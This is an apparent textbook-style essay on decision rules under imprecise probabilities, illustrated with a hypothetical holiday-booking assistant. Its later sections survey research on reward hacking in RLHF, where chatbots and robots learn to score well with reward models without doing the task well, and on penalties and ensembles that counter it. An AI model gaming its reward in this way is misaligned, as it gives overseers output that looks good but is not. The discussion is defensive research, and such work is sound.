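Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. With only two options, maximality and E-admissibility agree. The maximin choice need not be E-admissible, but it is always maximal, because an option that was better under every prior would also have a higher lower expectation. Troffaes also points out that fewer options survive each of the three tests as the credal set shrinks, whereas maximin usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance.

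### How a coin toss ends the disagreement

Suppose the assistant can also toss a coin to choose between the trek and the beach. The toss is worth 5 and beats the city break under every prior, so the assistant now rejects the city break under maximality too.

The same thing happens whenever the assistant can choose any random mixture of its options. If an option is best under some prior, no mixture can beat it under that prior, because a mixture is worth an average of the options in it. To show the converse, suppose the city break isn't best under any prior, and imagine a game in which the assistant picks a mixture and an opponent then picks a prior from the set. If the assistant moved second, after seeing the prior, it could always beat the city break. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the assistant does just as well moving first, as long as the set of priors is convex, so a single mixture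 beats the city break under every prior in the set.

Walley thought it reasonable to treat mixtures as available. Levi replied that they rarely are, and that if every mixture were always available, nobody could face a choice between just two options. Walley's assumption suits software better than people because a computer can easily generate random numbers, although a travel company might still forbid its assistant to choose holidays at random. If the company allows it, tossing a coin causes less difficulty than it did under maximin, which gave the assistant a reason to ignore a toss that selected the trek. Under E-admissibility, the assistant was already permitted to book the trek before the toss, so it has no reason to ignore the result.

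### The case for each rule

Levi defends E-admissibility by analogy with belief. Just as people should not accept a proposition they have ruled out as impossible, they should not choose an option that is not best under any distribution they still regard as permissible. Levi also objects that maximality ignores how good a compromise is. In Levi's terms, the city break is second best with theatre tickets and second worst without them. An assistant using maximality permits it in either case, because neither the trek nor the beach beats it under every permissible distribution. An assistant using E-admissibility permits it only with tickets.

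Walley's case for maximality starts from betting. The assistant prefers the trek to the voucher if it would pay something to exchange the voucher for the trek, whichever prior in the set is right. When it rejects an option on this basis, it can always name a better one, which helps if somebody asks for its reasons. If it rejects the city break under E-admissibility, it can only tell Alice that either the trek or the beach is better, not which one.

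Maximality also gives more consistent choices. Under E-admissibility, the assistant may book the city break when the only alternative is the trek or the only alternative is the beach, but not when both are available. Standard theories of choice forbid this pattern. Levi accepts it because permitting an option means only that some permissible distribution ranks it best, and a new option can change that.

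Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, compare the credal set to a committee of experts. Under E-admissibility, a decision-maker chooses an option that at least one expert considers best. Under maximality, some expert must prefer the chosen option to each rival, but it can be a different expert for each rival, even if these experts disagree sharply. Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that limits how far apart the experts' opinions may be. To be permitted, the city break needs one expert who gives H1 a probability of at most 0.4 and another who gives it at least 0.6, a gap of 0.2. If the city break were worth 4.9, the gap would shrink to 0.02. A designer who thinks E-admissibility is too strict about options that fall just short of being best could therefore allow a small gap.

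The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld sides with Levi, who once allowed maximality in special cases but gave it up after Seidenfeld criticized it. Seidenfeld used an example much like Alice's to show that maximin can select an option that isn't E-admissible. The trek and the beach each carry a serious risk of a wasted holiday, which may make the city break seem the sensible booking, but the utilities are supposed to include how bad a wasted holiday would be. If a utility of 0 doesn't reflect that, the designer should correct the number before changing the rule.

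### Finding the permitted options

A credal set can contain infinitely many priors, so the assistant can't check them one by one. For each option, it instead looks for a distribution that belongs to the set and makes the option at least as good as every other. For the city break, the conditions are

$$0.3 \le p \le 0.7, \qquad 10p \le 4, \qquad 10(1-p) \le 4$$

The last two require *p* to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. No number satisfies both, so the city break isn't E-admissible. The trek is E-admissible because every *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 satisfies its conditions.

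Because these conditions only add up multiples of the probabilities, this is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. Troffaes compares the computation each rule requires for *n* options. E-admissibility requires *n* linear programs, maximality requires *n*² − *n* lower expectations, and interval dominance requires 2*n* lower and upper expectations. For 1,000 options, the counts are 1,000, 999,000 and 2,000, although each program for E-admissibility is larger because it compares an option with all its rivals at once. Interval dominance can serve as a quick first filter, since it never removes an option that would pass the stricter tests.

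For value learning, the bigger obstacle is the number of variables, because each program has one for every value hypothesis. Two thousand hypotheses are manageable, but the Minecraft assistant's 10^400 possible goals are far too many unless the designer finds a way to group them.

### When several options remain

E-admissibility leaves the trek and the beach, and the assistant still has to book one of them. Levi suggests an optional second test, choosing the E-admissible option with the best security. One measure of security is the lower expectation, on which the trek and the beach tie at 3. The city break scores 4, but the assistant has already rejected it.

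Applying the tests in this order makes the choice depend on the available options in an odd way. If the beach is fully booked, the trek and the city break are both E-admissible, and the city break wins on security. If a place at the beach opens up, the assistant books the trek or the beach instead of the city break. Minimax regret led to the opposite switch. Levi accepts such reversals as a result of having no complete ranking of the options.

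Levi denies that the security test is pessimistic. In his view, the agent turns to security once its probabilities offer no more guidance, and doing so expresses a further value without treating the worst case as likely. The agent could measure security by the worst possible outcome or use a different second test. Walley likewise regards maximin as an optional way to choose among the maximal options. But the maximin choice is always maximal, so using maximin this way selects the city break again.

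Jansen and colleagues suggest comparing options by how much of the credal set each is best for. The trek is best for priors from 0.5 to 0.7 and the beach for priors from 0.3 to 0.5, so they tie again. If the set extended to 0.8, the trek would lead by 0.3 to 0.2. This measure is easy to compute, but it gives equal weight to intervals of equal length. That is close to putting a flat distribution over the priors, which the designer chose a credal set to avoid.

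The assistant could also pick at random, but this can lead to a worse result. Suppose the city break comes with theatre tickets and is worth 6, which makes it E-admissible along with the trek and the beach. Choosing among the three with equal probability is worth (10*p* + 10(1 − *p*) + 6)/3, or about 5.3, under every prior, which is less than the 6 from booking the city break. Jansen and colleagues prove that a random choice is E-admissible only if all the options it might select are tied for best under a single prior. The security test works better here, since the city break scores 6 on it and neither of the others scores more than 3.

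Finally, the assistant can let Alice choose. The options it offers her should sometimes differ from those it could book by itself. The city break with theatre tickets is a good hedge for an assistant that doesn't know whether she wants adventure or rest. If Alice knows, she doesn't need the hedge and will choose the trek or the beach, either of which can be worth 10 to her. The assistant then only needs to offer the options that are best under at least one value hypothesis. If her own values are unsettled, she may want the compromise, so the assistant should offer it too.

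### A language model that commits only when one answer survives

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* applies interval dominance to question answering. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected utility of an answer is its probability of being correct. The model commits to an answer when its lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers that no other answer dominates. With Alice's original four options, an assistant that followed this policy would list three of them before the magazine. After the magazine it would book the trek, because the trek is then worth at least 6.3 and nothing else can be worth more than 4.

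The experiment used three small open models, each with five trained add-ons. The models committed to an answer on 73–91% of multiple-choice questions, and 89–98% of those answers were correct. The lists of surviving answers contained 1.1 to 1.5 options on average and included the correct one for 89–98% of questions. The experiment also included a test of whether the models would hold back when irrelevant information replaced the supporting information. The rate of commitment fell from 87–92% to 65–71% on one multiple-choice test, and from 31–48% to 4–8% on open-ended questions about a passage.

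A simpler approach is to average the five add-ons and answer only when confidence exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the averaged system answered as many questions about intact passages as the credal one did. When given the wrong passages, the averaged version of one model still answered more than twice as many questions as the credal version. Keeping the add-ons' disagreement as a set, rather than averaging it away, therefore gave some protection against answering from the wrong passage.

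The rule has no threshold to adjust, but it still reflects a view about the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, silence 0 and a wrong answer −κ. If the lower probability of an answer is P, maximin favours giving it when P − κ(1 − P) is at least 0, or

$$P \ge \frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}$$

The credal models' decisions matched this formula with κ = 1 on almost every question, as if a mistake were as bad as a correct answer is good. If a mistake were nine times as bad, as it might be with a non-refundable trek, P would have to be at least 0.9. A designer who chooses interval dominance because it has no settings could therefore end up with an assistant that is too bold.

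Commitment also measures only whether the add-ons agree. One model committed on 97% of harmful requests, compared with 38% of ordinary instructions. The answers it committed to were refusals, as its developers wanted, but the add-ons agreed because they all shared the same safety training. If that training had produced a bad answer, they could have agreed on it just as strongly.

### Two bets and a certain gain

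Rules that permit several actions can also go wrong when one decision follows another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) describes two bets offered to an agent in quick succession. In Alice's case, the assistant loses $10 on bet A if she wants adventure and wins $15 if she doesn't. On bet B, it wins $15 if she wants adventure and loses $10 if she doesn't. The assistant knows that both offers are coming and that it will learn nothing about Alice between them.

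Let the probability that she wants adventure range from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p*, which is anywhere from −$5 to $12.50. Bet B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10, which is anywhere from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet is bad under some priors, so an assistant that evaluates it separately may refuse it under all three rules. Yet accepting both bets brings in $5 whatever Alice wants. Elga holds that a perfectly rational agent would accept at least one of them. (It need not accept both, since an agent that is confident Alice wants adventure will prefer bet B alone.)

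Elga considers several repairs and rejects them all:

- The assistant could bet according to the midpoint of its interval, 0.45. It would then value a $100 ticket on H1 at exactly $45. If its evidence justifies such an exact price, there is little reason to object to an exact probability.
- It could narrow its interval after each choice, so that refusing bet A raised the lower end to 0.6. But a choice is not evidence. Putting on a raincoat shouldn't make anyone more confident that it will rain.
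- It could plan to accept bet B if it refuses bet A. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. Bet B offers her the same money whether or not she has refused bet A, so it is hard to see why her earlier refusal should bind her.

Levi had already answered a similar worry of Walley's in 1999. If an agent foresees both decisions, it should consider them together. The assistant then has four plans to compare:

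| Plan | Expected value | Best when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | $0 | Never |
| Accept A only | 15 − 25*p* | Below 0.4 |
| Accept both | $5 | Between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Accept B only | 25*p* − 10 | Above 0.6 |

E-admissibility permits every plan except refusing both bets. Elga would ask why the assistant must keep to its plan when bet B arrives. That is a serious question about human rationality, but designers can largely avoid it by building an assistant that carries out its chosen plan. The problem remains for decisions that nobody foresaw. An assistant that makes thousands of bookings with the same unresolved doubt could miss many certain gains of this kind.

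Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that maximin avoids the trap if the agent can predict its own later choice. If the assistant has accepted bet A, it will also accept bet B, because holding both bets guarantees $5, while the lower expectation of bet A alone is −$5. If it has refused bet A, it will also refuse bet B, whose lower expectation is −$7.50. The assistant can therefore predict that accepting bet A leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing, so it accepts bet A.

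Chandler also proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can all allow the double refusal even when the agent has this self-knowledge. Whatever the agent does about bet A, it may still accept or refuse bet B, so it can't be sure of completing the pair. Maximin therefore has the advantage here, although it is the rule under which the assistant books a city break that no prior recommends. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes the argument, but adds, crediting Seidenfeld, that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. That is troubling in a system meant to learn what people want.

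### When the rules permit almost everything

Permissive rules may give almost no guidance to an agent whose decisions might have enormous remote consequences. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) raises this problem for people who want to do as much good as possible. *Summary*, a forum post about the paper, describes a choice between two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation saves a child's life for about every $5,000 it receives, and Make-A-Wish grants a sick child's wish for about $7,500. Saving lives may also affect population size, political institutions and even the chance of human extinction, and nobody knows in which direction. If people in the distant future count as much as people alive today, these effects could outweigh everything else, including the seemingly obvious advantage of saving a child's life for less money.

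Suppose the malaria charity's direct advantage is worth 1. Its remote effects change the probability of an outcome worth 1,000,000, but the evidence only shows that the change is between −0.00001 and 0.00001. The total advantage then lies between −9 and 11. Some distributions in the set favour the malaria charity and others favour the alternative, so maximality permits a donor to give to either. Better evidence about malaria nets won't help unless it also reduces the doubt about the remote effects. Mogensen claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out, and is inclined to believe the usual ranking of charities without knowing how to defend it.

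The same could happen to Alice's assistant. If she cares about everyone who will ever live, and the remote effects of each holiday could be worth anything from −10 to 10, independently of the others, then even after she has bought the climbing magazine, the voucher is best under some distribution in the set. An assistant that returned every unresolved choice to her would now return every choice. One commenter on *Summary* also worries about ordinary decisions, such as whether to have children, where the arguments on each side are hard to weigh and maximality might permit either choice.

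*Bracketing Cluelessness*, a 2025 response, develops the common-sense idea that people should base their decisions on the consequences they are not clueless about. In the paper, this means leaving out speculative effects such as population growth and comparing the lives saved with the wishes granted. Alice's assistant could do the same and book the trek. But an effect can be both hard to predict and far more important than anything the assistant can predict, so convenience alone doesn't justify ignoring it.

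Commenters on the forum post proposed weighting the distributions in the set. The philosopher Richard Y Chappell argued that if the reasoning were sound, a donor might as well support an organization that spread malaria. Chappell considers this clearly false and would give each distribution a precise weight, which reduces the set to a single prior. Another commenter replied that choosing weights because they produce a welcome conclusion would be motivated reasoning. This commenter suggested that the donor instead use several systems of weights, none of them privileged, and support the malaria charity if it came out ahead under all of them.

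In reply to Chappell, Mogensen attributed the problem to standard models of imprecise belief having too little structure. The evidence may not rule out a distribution under which saving children's lives does more harm than good, but maximality gives that distribution too much influence over what is permissible. Mogensen and David Thorstad had considered rules modelled on voting, which take account of how much of the set of distributions favours each option, but they were not especially convinced by those either.

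## Between averaging and the worst case

An assistant that applies maximin to priors from 0.3 to 0.7 judges the trek entirely by the prior of 0.3, even if it has good reason to think that prior unlikely. Maximality and E-admissibility ignore such reasons too. An assistant with a hyperprior does weight its priors, but if it maximizes expected utility, the weights affect its choice only through the average prior. Several rules lie between these extremes. They keep the weights but mark an option down when its expected utility varies across the priors, which economists call ambiguity aversion. (The calculations about Alice, and about the answers A and B below, are invented as before.)

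### A curved average

The best-known rule of this kind is the smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). The assistant works out an option's expected utility under each prior θ, passes each result through an increasing function φ, and averages using the hyperprior's weights η. It then applies the inverse of φ to return to the original scale:

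$$V(a) = \varphi^{-1}\left(\sum_\theta \eta(\theta)\,\varphi\big(E_\theta[a]\big)\right)$$

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as it rises, a loss under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another, so variation lowers an option's value. A common choice is φ(x) = −e^(−αx), where α measures the aversion. The formula becomes

$$V(a) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\ln \sum_\theta \eta(\theta)\,e^{-\alpha E_\theta[a]}$$

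Suppose the prior for H1 is either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal weight, as it was for the booking company with two offices. The trek is then worth 3 or 7. With α = 1, its value is −ln((e⁻³ + e⁻⁷)/2), or about 3.7, which is less than the city break's value of 4. With α = 0.1, its value is about 4.8, so the trek is the better choice. The choice switches at α ≈ 0.61. The trek's value approaches its average of 5 as α approaches 0, and falls towards 3, the maximin value, as α grows.

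After Alice buys the climbing magazine, the weights on the two offices become 0.38 and 0.62, and the trek is worth 6.3 or 9.0. Even with α = 1, its overall value is 7.2, so the assistant books it.

Unlike Gilboa and Schmeidler's set of priors, the smooth model represents the assistant's beliefs (the weights) separately from its caution (φ), so a designer can improve one without changing the other.

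However, the assistant may abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose the magazine is weaker evidence, with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.4, and the city break is worth 5.5. The plan "book the trek after a climbing magazine and the beach after a spa magazine" is worth 6 for either office, so an assistant with α = 1 will adopt it. Then Alice buys the climbing magazine. The trek is now worth 3.9 if she is southern and 7.8 if she is northern. The assistant values it at 4.7 overall, so it books the city break instead. It would do the same after a spa magazine. Each half of the plan is ambiguous on its own, but the ambiguity cancels out when the halves are combined. An assistant that averages would value the trek at 6 after the climbing magazine and keep to the plan. As with Elga's two bets, an assistant built to carry out its chosen plan would avoid the problem.

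### Choosing how averse to be

A value of α is meaningful only relative to a unit of utility. If the designer rescales Alice's utilities to run from 0 to 100 and leaves α at 0.1, the trek is worth 37 and the city break 40, so the assistant switches to the city break even though nothing about Alice has changed. The designer can't infer the appropriate α from her error-free choices.

The choice also depends on where each hypothesis sets its zero. Adding 10 to the value of every option under H2 reverses the choice here, as it did with maximin. The trek becomes worth 10 under both priors, while the city break, worth 11 or 7 depending on the prior, has an overall value of 7.7 at α = 1. An assistant that averages would prefer the trek by 1 both before and after the change.

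Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a simpler compromise in *Unreliable Probabilities, Risk Taking, and Decision Making* (1982). They give each distribution a degree of reliability, discard those below a threshold, and apply maximin to the rest. Suppose the assistant has three estimates of the probability that Alice is adventurous: 0.3 from an old brochure (reliability 0.2), 0.45 from a survey (reliability 0.9) and 0.7 from a language model (reliability 0.6). With a threshold of 0.1, it keeps all three and chooses the city break, because the trek's expected value could be as low as 3. With a threshold of 0.5, it drops the brochure and chooses the trek, because the trek's expected value is now at least 4.5.

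The reliabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the assistant never averages with them, so they require less of the designer than a hyperprior does. But the threshold makes the rule abrupt. At a threshold of 0.2, a brochure with a reliability of 0.21 determines the booking by itself, while one with a reliability of 0.19 has no influence. The smooth model avoids this jump but needs exact weights.

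### Two kinds of spread

The trek's utility is 10 or 0 depending on what Alice wants, and its expected utility is 7 or 3 depending on which office she used. The smooth model penalizes only the variation in expected utility. A designer could instead apply the same formula to the utilities themselves. The table gives the value of the trek before the magazine, when the city break is worth 4.

| What the penalty applies to | α = 0.1 | α = 1 |
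|---|---|---|
| Expected utility across priors, two offices | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Expected utility across priors, one office with an even mix | 5 | 5 |
| Utility itself, either company | 3.8 | 0.7 |

In the last row, the result again depends only on the overall probability of 0.5, so the rest of the hyperprior makes no difference. That assistant is cautious about not knowing what Alice wants, however good its prior is. At α = 1, it would send her the voucher, worth 2, rather than book the trek. This kind of caution faces the same objection as maximin, that the utilities should already reflect it.

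Machine learning researchers use both penalties and don't always distinguish them. Suppose half the people who label training data love an answer and the other half hate it. Ten reward models that each produce a single score may all give the answer nearly the same middling score. A model that predicts the whole range of people's scores will predict a wide one. Disagreement among the ten models resembles the spread across priors, because each model is one estimate of an average. The predicted range is closer to the spread in utility.

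Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures both how uncertain the estimates are and how much people disagree, and reduces an agent's reward when either is high. This is a reasonable precaution if the aim is to avoid any answer that might go badly, but the agent will then avoid options on which people are known to differ, even when nobody doubts the estimates.

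### The average of the worst cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, gave an early compromise for systems that learn from demonstrations. Earlier methods had mostly planned either for the average reward function or for the worst one. Their method, BROIL, uses conditional value at risk, which is the average result over the worst share *t* of cases. For a result X,

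$$\text{CVaR}_t[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,\sigma - X)\big]\right)$$

and BROIL chooses the policy that maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[X] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_t[X]$$

After the climbing magazine, the trek is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. Its worst half combines the 0.2 probability at 0 with 0.3 of the probability at 10, for an average of 6. Its worst fifth averages 0. If the designer sets *t* to 0.2, the trek scores 8λ and the city break scores 4, so the assistant books the trek when λ is above one-half. The maximization over σ lets a computer solve the whole problem as a linear program. Judging a policy only by the result at the edge of the tail would ignore how bad the rest of the tail is and lead to an NP-hard problem.

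In one test, a factory had to decide when to replace expensive parts in ageing machines. Waiting too long had an uncertain and occasionally huge cost. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible reward functions and set *t* to 1%. With λ = 1, the system never replaced anything, because waiting was cheaper on average. With λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values gave up a little average reward for much better results in the tail.

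In another test, BROIL's route depended on how it defined a bad result. A demonstrator crossed a grid on white squares, avoiding the red ones, and never visited one corner. A version of BROIL that used only total reward took a shortcut from that corner through a red square, because the white squares might also carry a penalty and the longer route crossed more of them. Another version measured reward relative to the demonstrator's and, with a small λ, took the longer route on white squares. Subtracting the demonstrator's reward under each reward function also cancels any constant added to that function, so the second version depends on the unit of the utility scale but not on its zero.

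*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to robots with continuous movements. A simulated robot had to learn from three pairs of demonstrations to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. With this method it collected 8.4 pieces on average, compared with 3.4 for the best rival method and 1.6 for a system that used the average of the same distribution over reward functions. The average function rewarded being in the white area about as much as picking up rubbish, so an agent could score well by idling there. Some of the individual functions penalized being in the white area, so a robot that took those functions into account had to pick up rubbish to score well.

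In this experiment, caution made the robot more useful, which is surprising given the slot machine results for worst-case agents. But Javed and colleagues reported the best setting of λ for this task, and a designer would have to choose λ without seeing the results. In a separate navigation task, λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 both on average reward and in the tail, apparently because learning became unstable. Replacing conditional value at risk with an exponential penalty gave similar results.

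Both versions of BROIL apply their penalty to a single distribution over reward functions, so a hyperprior would collapse here too, as in the last row of the table.

### An adversary who has to pay

Chatbot developers have their own reason for caution. In RLHF, they train a chatbot to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, but the chatbot can learn to give answers that score well without being good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes this problem, known as reward hacking, as decision-making with a misspecified model, and gives repetitive and overly long answers as examples. A common remedy is to subtract a multiple of a measure of uncertainty from each score.

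*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a particular penalty. Let *p* be the distribution over the reward *r* of an answer. An imaginary adversary may replace *p* with any distribution Q, but pays for the change in proportion to the KL divergence between them. With α for aversion as before, the effective reward of the answer is

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \frac{1}{\alpha} D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, p) \right\}$$

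To find the minimum, let Q* be the distribution proportional to p(r)e^(−αr), which shifts probability towards low rewards. Writing out the definition of the divergence shows that, for every Q, the quantity in braces equals

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} D_{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, Q^*) - \frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-\alpha r}\right]$$

The first term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*. The effective reward is therefore

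$$\tilde r = -\frac{1}{\alpha} \ln \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-\alpha r}\right]$$

This is the exponential formula from the smooth ambiguity model, with rewards in place of expected utilities. The adversary also illustrates the earlier result for Alice. At α = 1, the adversary moves the weight on the southern office from 0.5 to 0.98, which reduces the expected value of the trek to 3.07. Adding the penalty of 0.60 brings the total back to 3.7.

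Three existing ways of combining an ensemble of reward models follow from the formula:

- As α approaches 0, changing the distribution becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the effective reward is the mean score.
- As α grows without limit, changes cost nothing, and the effective reward is the lowest score in the ensemble.
- If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation of e^(−αr) is e^(−αμ + α²σ²/2), and the effective reward is exactly μ − ασ²/2.

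As an example of the third case, suppose answer A has a mean score of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, while answer B has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With α = 1, A gets 6 − 2 = 4 and B gets 5 − 0.125, or about 4.9, so B wins. With α = 0.25, A gets 5.5 and B about 5.0, so A wins.

Penalizing the variance can give bad results when the distribution isn't normal. The two offices give the trek expected values of 3 and 7, with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. At α = 2, the variance formula values the trek at 1, lower than either office's estimate, while the exact formula gives 3.3. The paper still recommends the variance formula for small ensembles, because a handful of models is too few to estimate the distribution's shape. With five models, even the variance estimate is uncertain by about 71%.

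The derivation doesn't determine how cautious to be. The paper sets 1/α equal to the strength of the penalty for drifting from the chatbot's original behaviour, which removes one free setting, but acknowledges that the two have different purposes and need not match. It also derives an optimistic formula, with the signs reversed, by treating high reward as evidence of success and averaging over the uncertainty. At α = 1, that formula would value the trek at 6.3. A developer who only wanted the highest expected reward would use neither formula, since the training objective is linear in the reward and the mean is enough. The case for the pessimistic formula therefore rests on the belief that training will exploit the reward model's mistakes.

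### What the experiments measured

A penalty for uncertainty helps only if the measured uncertainty is high where the reward model is wrong. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of measuring it: an ensemble of small networks on top of one language model, an ensemble of lightweight add-ons, random deletion of parts of a network, and a Bayesian treatment of the last layer. Each method gave every answer a range of possible rewards. The paper counted a comparison as confident when the two answers' ranges didn't overlap, which is interval dominance applied to reward models. Its score rewarded methods for confident correct comparisons and penalized them for confident wrong ones.

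The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of small networks on one of the three training sets. The starting model mattered more than the method, and models already tuned to predict human preferences gave better results than general ones. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

They also point out that the missing zero causes a practical problem. Two models that agree on every comparison can still appear to disagree widely, because one may score everything higher. The researchers avoided this by pulling each model's scores towards zero during training. A developer who omitted that step could end up penalizing meaningless differences in score.

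Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to predict a range for each score and used held-out data to adjust the ranges so that they contain the true score about 90% of the time. On the half of the test answers with the narrowest ranges, the model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in people's scores in three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competing methods. A model with no measure of uncertainty, tested on a random half, explained 36%, 56% and 85%.

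So the ranges identify answers on which the model is reliable. In the abstract, Pan and colleagues also claim that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments cover only the prediction of scores, and they leave broader tests with a chatbot in training to later work. Those tests matter because the 90% guarantee applies to answers like those in the held-out data, but training pushes a chatbot towards unusual ones.

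Two other studies did train agents. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, in small grid worlds with simulated annotators. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* trained ten identically configured reward models, which gave noticeably different scores to the same answer. It then made the penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour larger for answers on which the reward models disagreed. The study trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, with this adjusted penalty and 80 with the usual one, and scored them all with a larger reward model that stood in for the truth. The average scores were statistically indistinguishable, but only 5% of the copies trained with the adjusted penalty did worse than the original GPT-2, compared with 29% of the others.

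The risk also fell in six further comparisons, which used larger models, though sometimes only slightly, such as from 48% to 41%. In these comparisons, the researchers drew each noisy reward at random from a range and treated the midpoint as the true reward. The errors were therefore random and would average out, which makes them the easiest kind to guard against.

### A game over uncertain preferences

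All these methods assume that a reward function exists. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, start instead from a table of probabilities that people prefer one answer to another, which can include circular preferences. They treat training as a game. The system picks a policy π for answering, and an opponent picks a rival policy ν along with a table *p* that differs from the estimated table *p*\* by no more than a budget B:

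$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu}\;\min_{p\,:\,D(p \Vert p^*) \le B}\; P_p(\pi \succ \nu)$$

Here D is the sum of the KL divergences over all pairs of answers, and the last term is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to one from ν. (The full version also penalizes both policies for drifting from a reference model.) The value the system secures in this game is a lower bound on its win rate against any rival, as long as the true table is within the budget B. The previous formula penalized each change the adversary made, whereas this one limits the total change. With B = 0 the system uses its estimates unchanged, and a very large B brings back the worst case.

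Solving the game exactly is hard in general, so Ahmed and colleagues solve a simpler one whose value exceeds the original's by at most a small error they can control. They tested this on 60 small games in which the preferences among three answers formed a cycle, and one preference was so slight that a small error could reverse it. When the training and test budgets matched, the robust policy had a better guarantee than the ordinary one in all 60 games, by 1.6 to 4.9 percentage points. It closed more than 90% of the gap to the best possible guarantee. But a policy trained with an overly cautious budget of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one in every game when the test allowed only 0.05, and the method does not give designers a way to choose the right budget.

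Ahmed and colleagues tested summaries of online posts using three language models as judges, none of which had played a part in training. In five of six comparisons, the judges preferred the robust system's summaries 58–73% of the time, and the sixth was a tie. The judges' preferences differed from the training preferences in ways nobody had designed, so this is better evidence than a test with artificial noise. However, the large-scale version only approximates the method they analysed, so, as they say, the result isn't evidence for the guarantee.

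### Errors that every model shares

Singha's method explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the measured uncertainty. If every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, the measured disagreement can be zero while the error is large. Suppose ten reward models have learned only from magazine purchases, and all ten score the trek 9 for a customer who reads about mountains but wants a beach. The mean is 9, the lowest score is 9 and the variance is 0, so the choice of α makes no difference.

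Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of the error an ensemble can remove. Let each of J models have errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. The variance of the error in their mean score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Dividing σ² by this gives the number of independent models that would do as well.

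| Models in the ensemble | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Averaging a hundred models with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 reduces variance less than averaging two independent ones. The expected disagreement among J models with correlation ρ is σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, which shrinks as the correlation rises. Higher correlation therefore makes the ensemble look more trustworthy even though averaging helps less.

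Selecting answers by score makes this worse. Afrin and Shihab prove that if a system generates K answers and picks the one with the highest mean score, that score overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2*v* ln K) on average, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the question. Here *v* is the variance of the error in the mean score, and the proof assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For five models with σ = 1 and errors correlated at 0.6, the limit is 2.5 for a hundred answers and 3.5 for ten thousand. If the errors were independent, the limit for a hundred answers would be 1.4.

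The scores alone cannot reveal the error that all the models share, much as behaviour alone cannot distinguish between reward functions that fit it equally well. If an answer's quality were higher by some amount and every model's error on it were lower by the same amount, the scores and the disagreement between models would not change. For example, ten scores of 9 are equally consistent with a trek worth 9 that every model scores correctly and a trek worth 0 that every model overrates by 9.

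More varied models help if their errors are less correlated. Afrin and Shihab cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when the models already differed before preference training. Even then, all the members missed some of the same faults. Varying the random seed is easy, but it can't remove an error that comes from the data or from an assumption all the models share, such as Boltzmann rationality.

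Detecting a shared error takes evidence from outside the ensemble, and a single outside judge isn't enough. When its scores are subtracted from the models', any mistakes the judge makes look like an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures solve this problem if their mistakes are independent of each other and of the models', because then only the models' real errors show up in both comparisons. They suggest pairing measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check of correctness and a separate judge. For holidays, the assistant could use Alice's rating of a trip and whether she later books a similar one, although bad weather might affect both.

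## Asking, deferring and accepting shutdown

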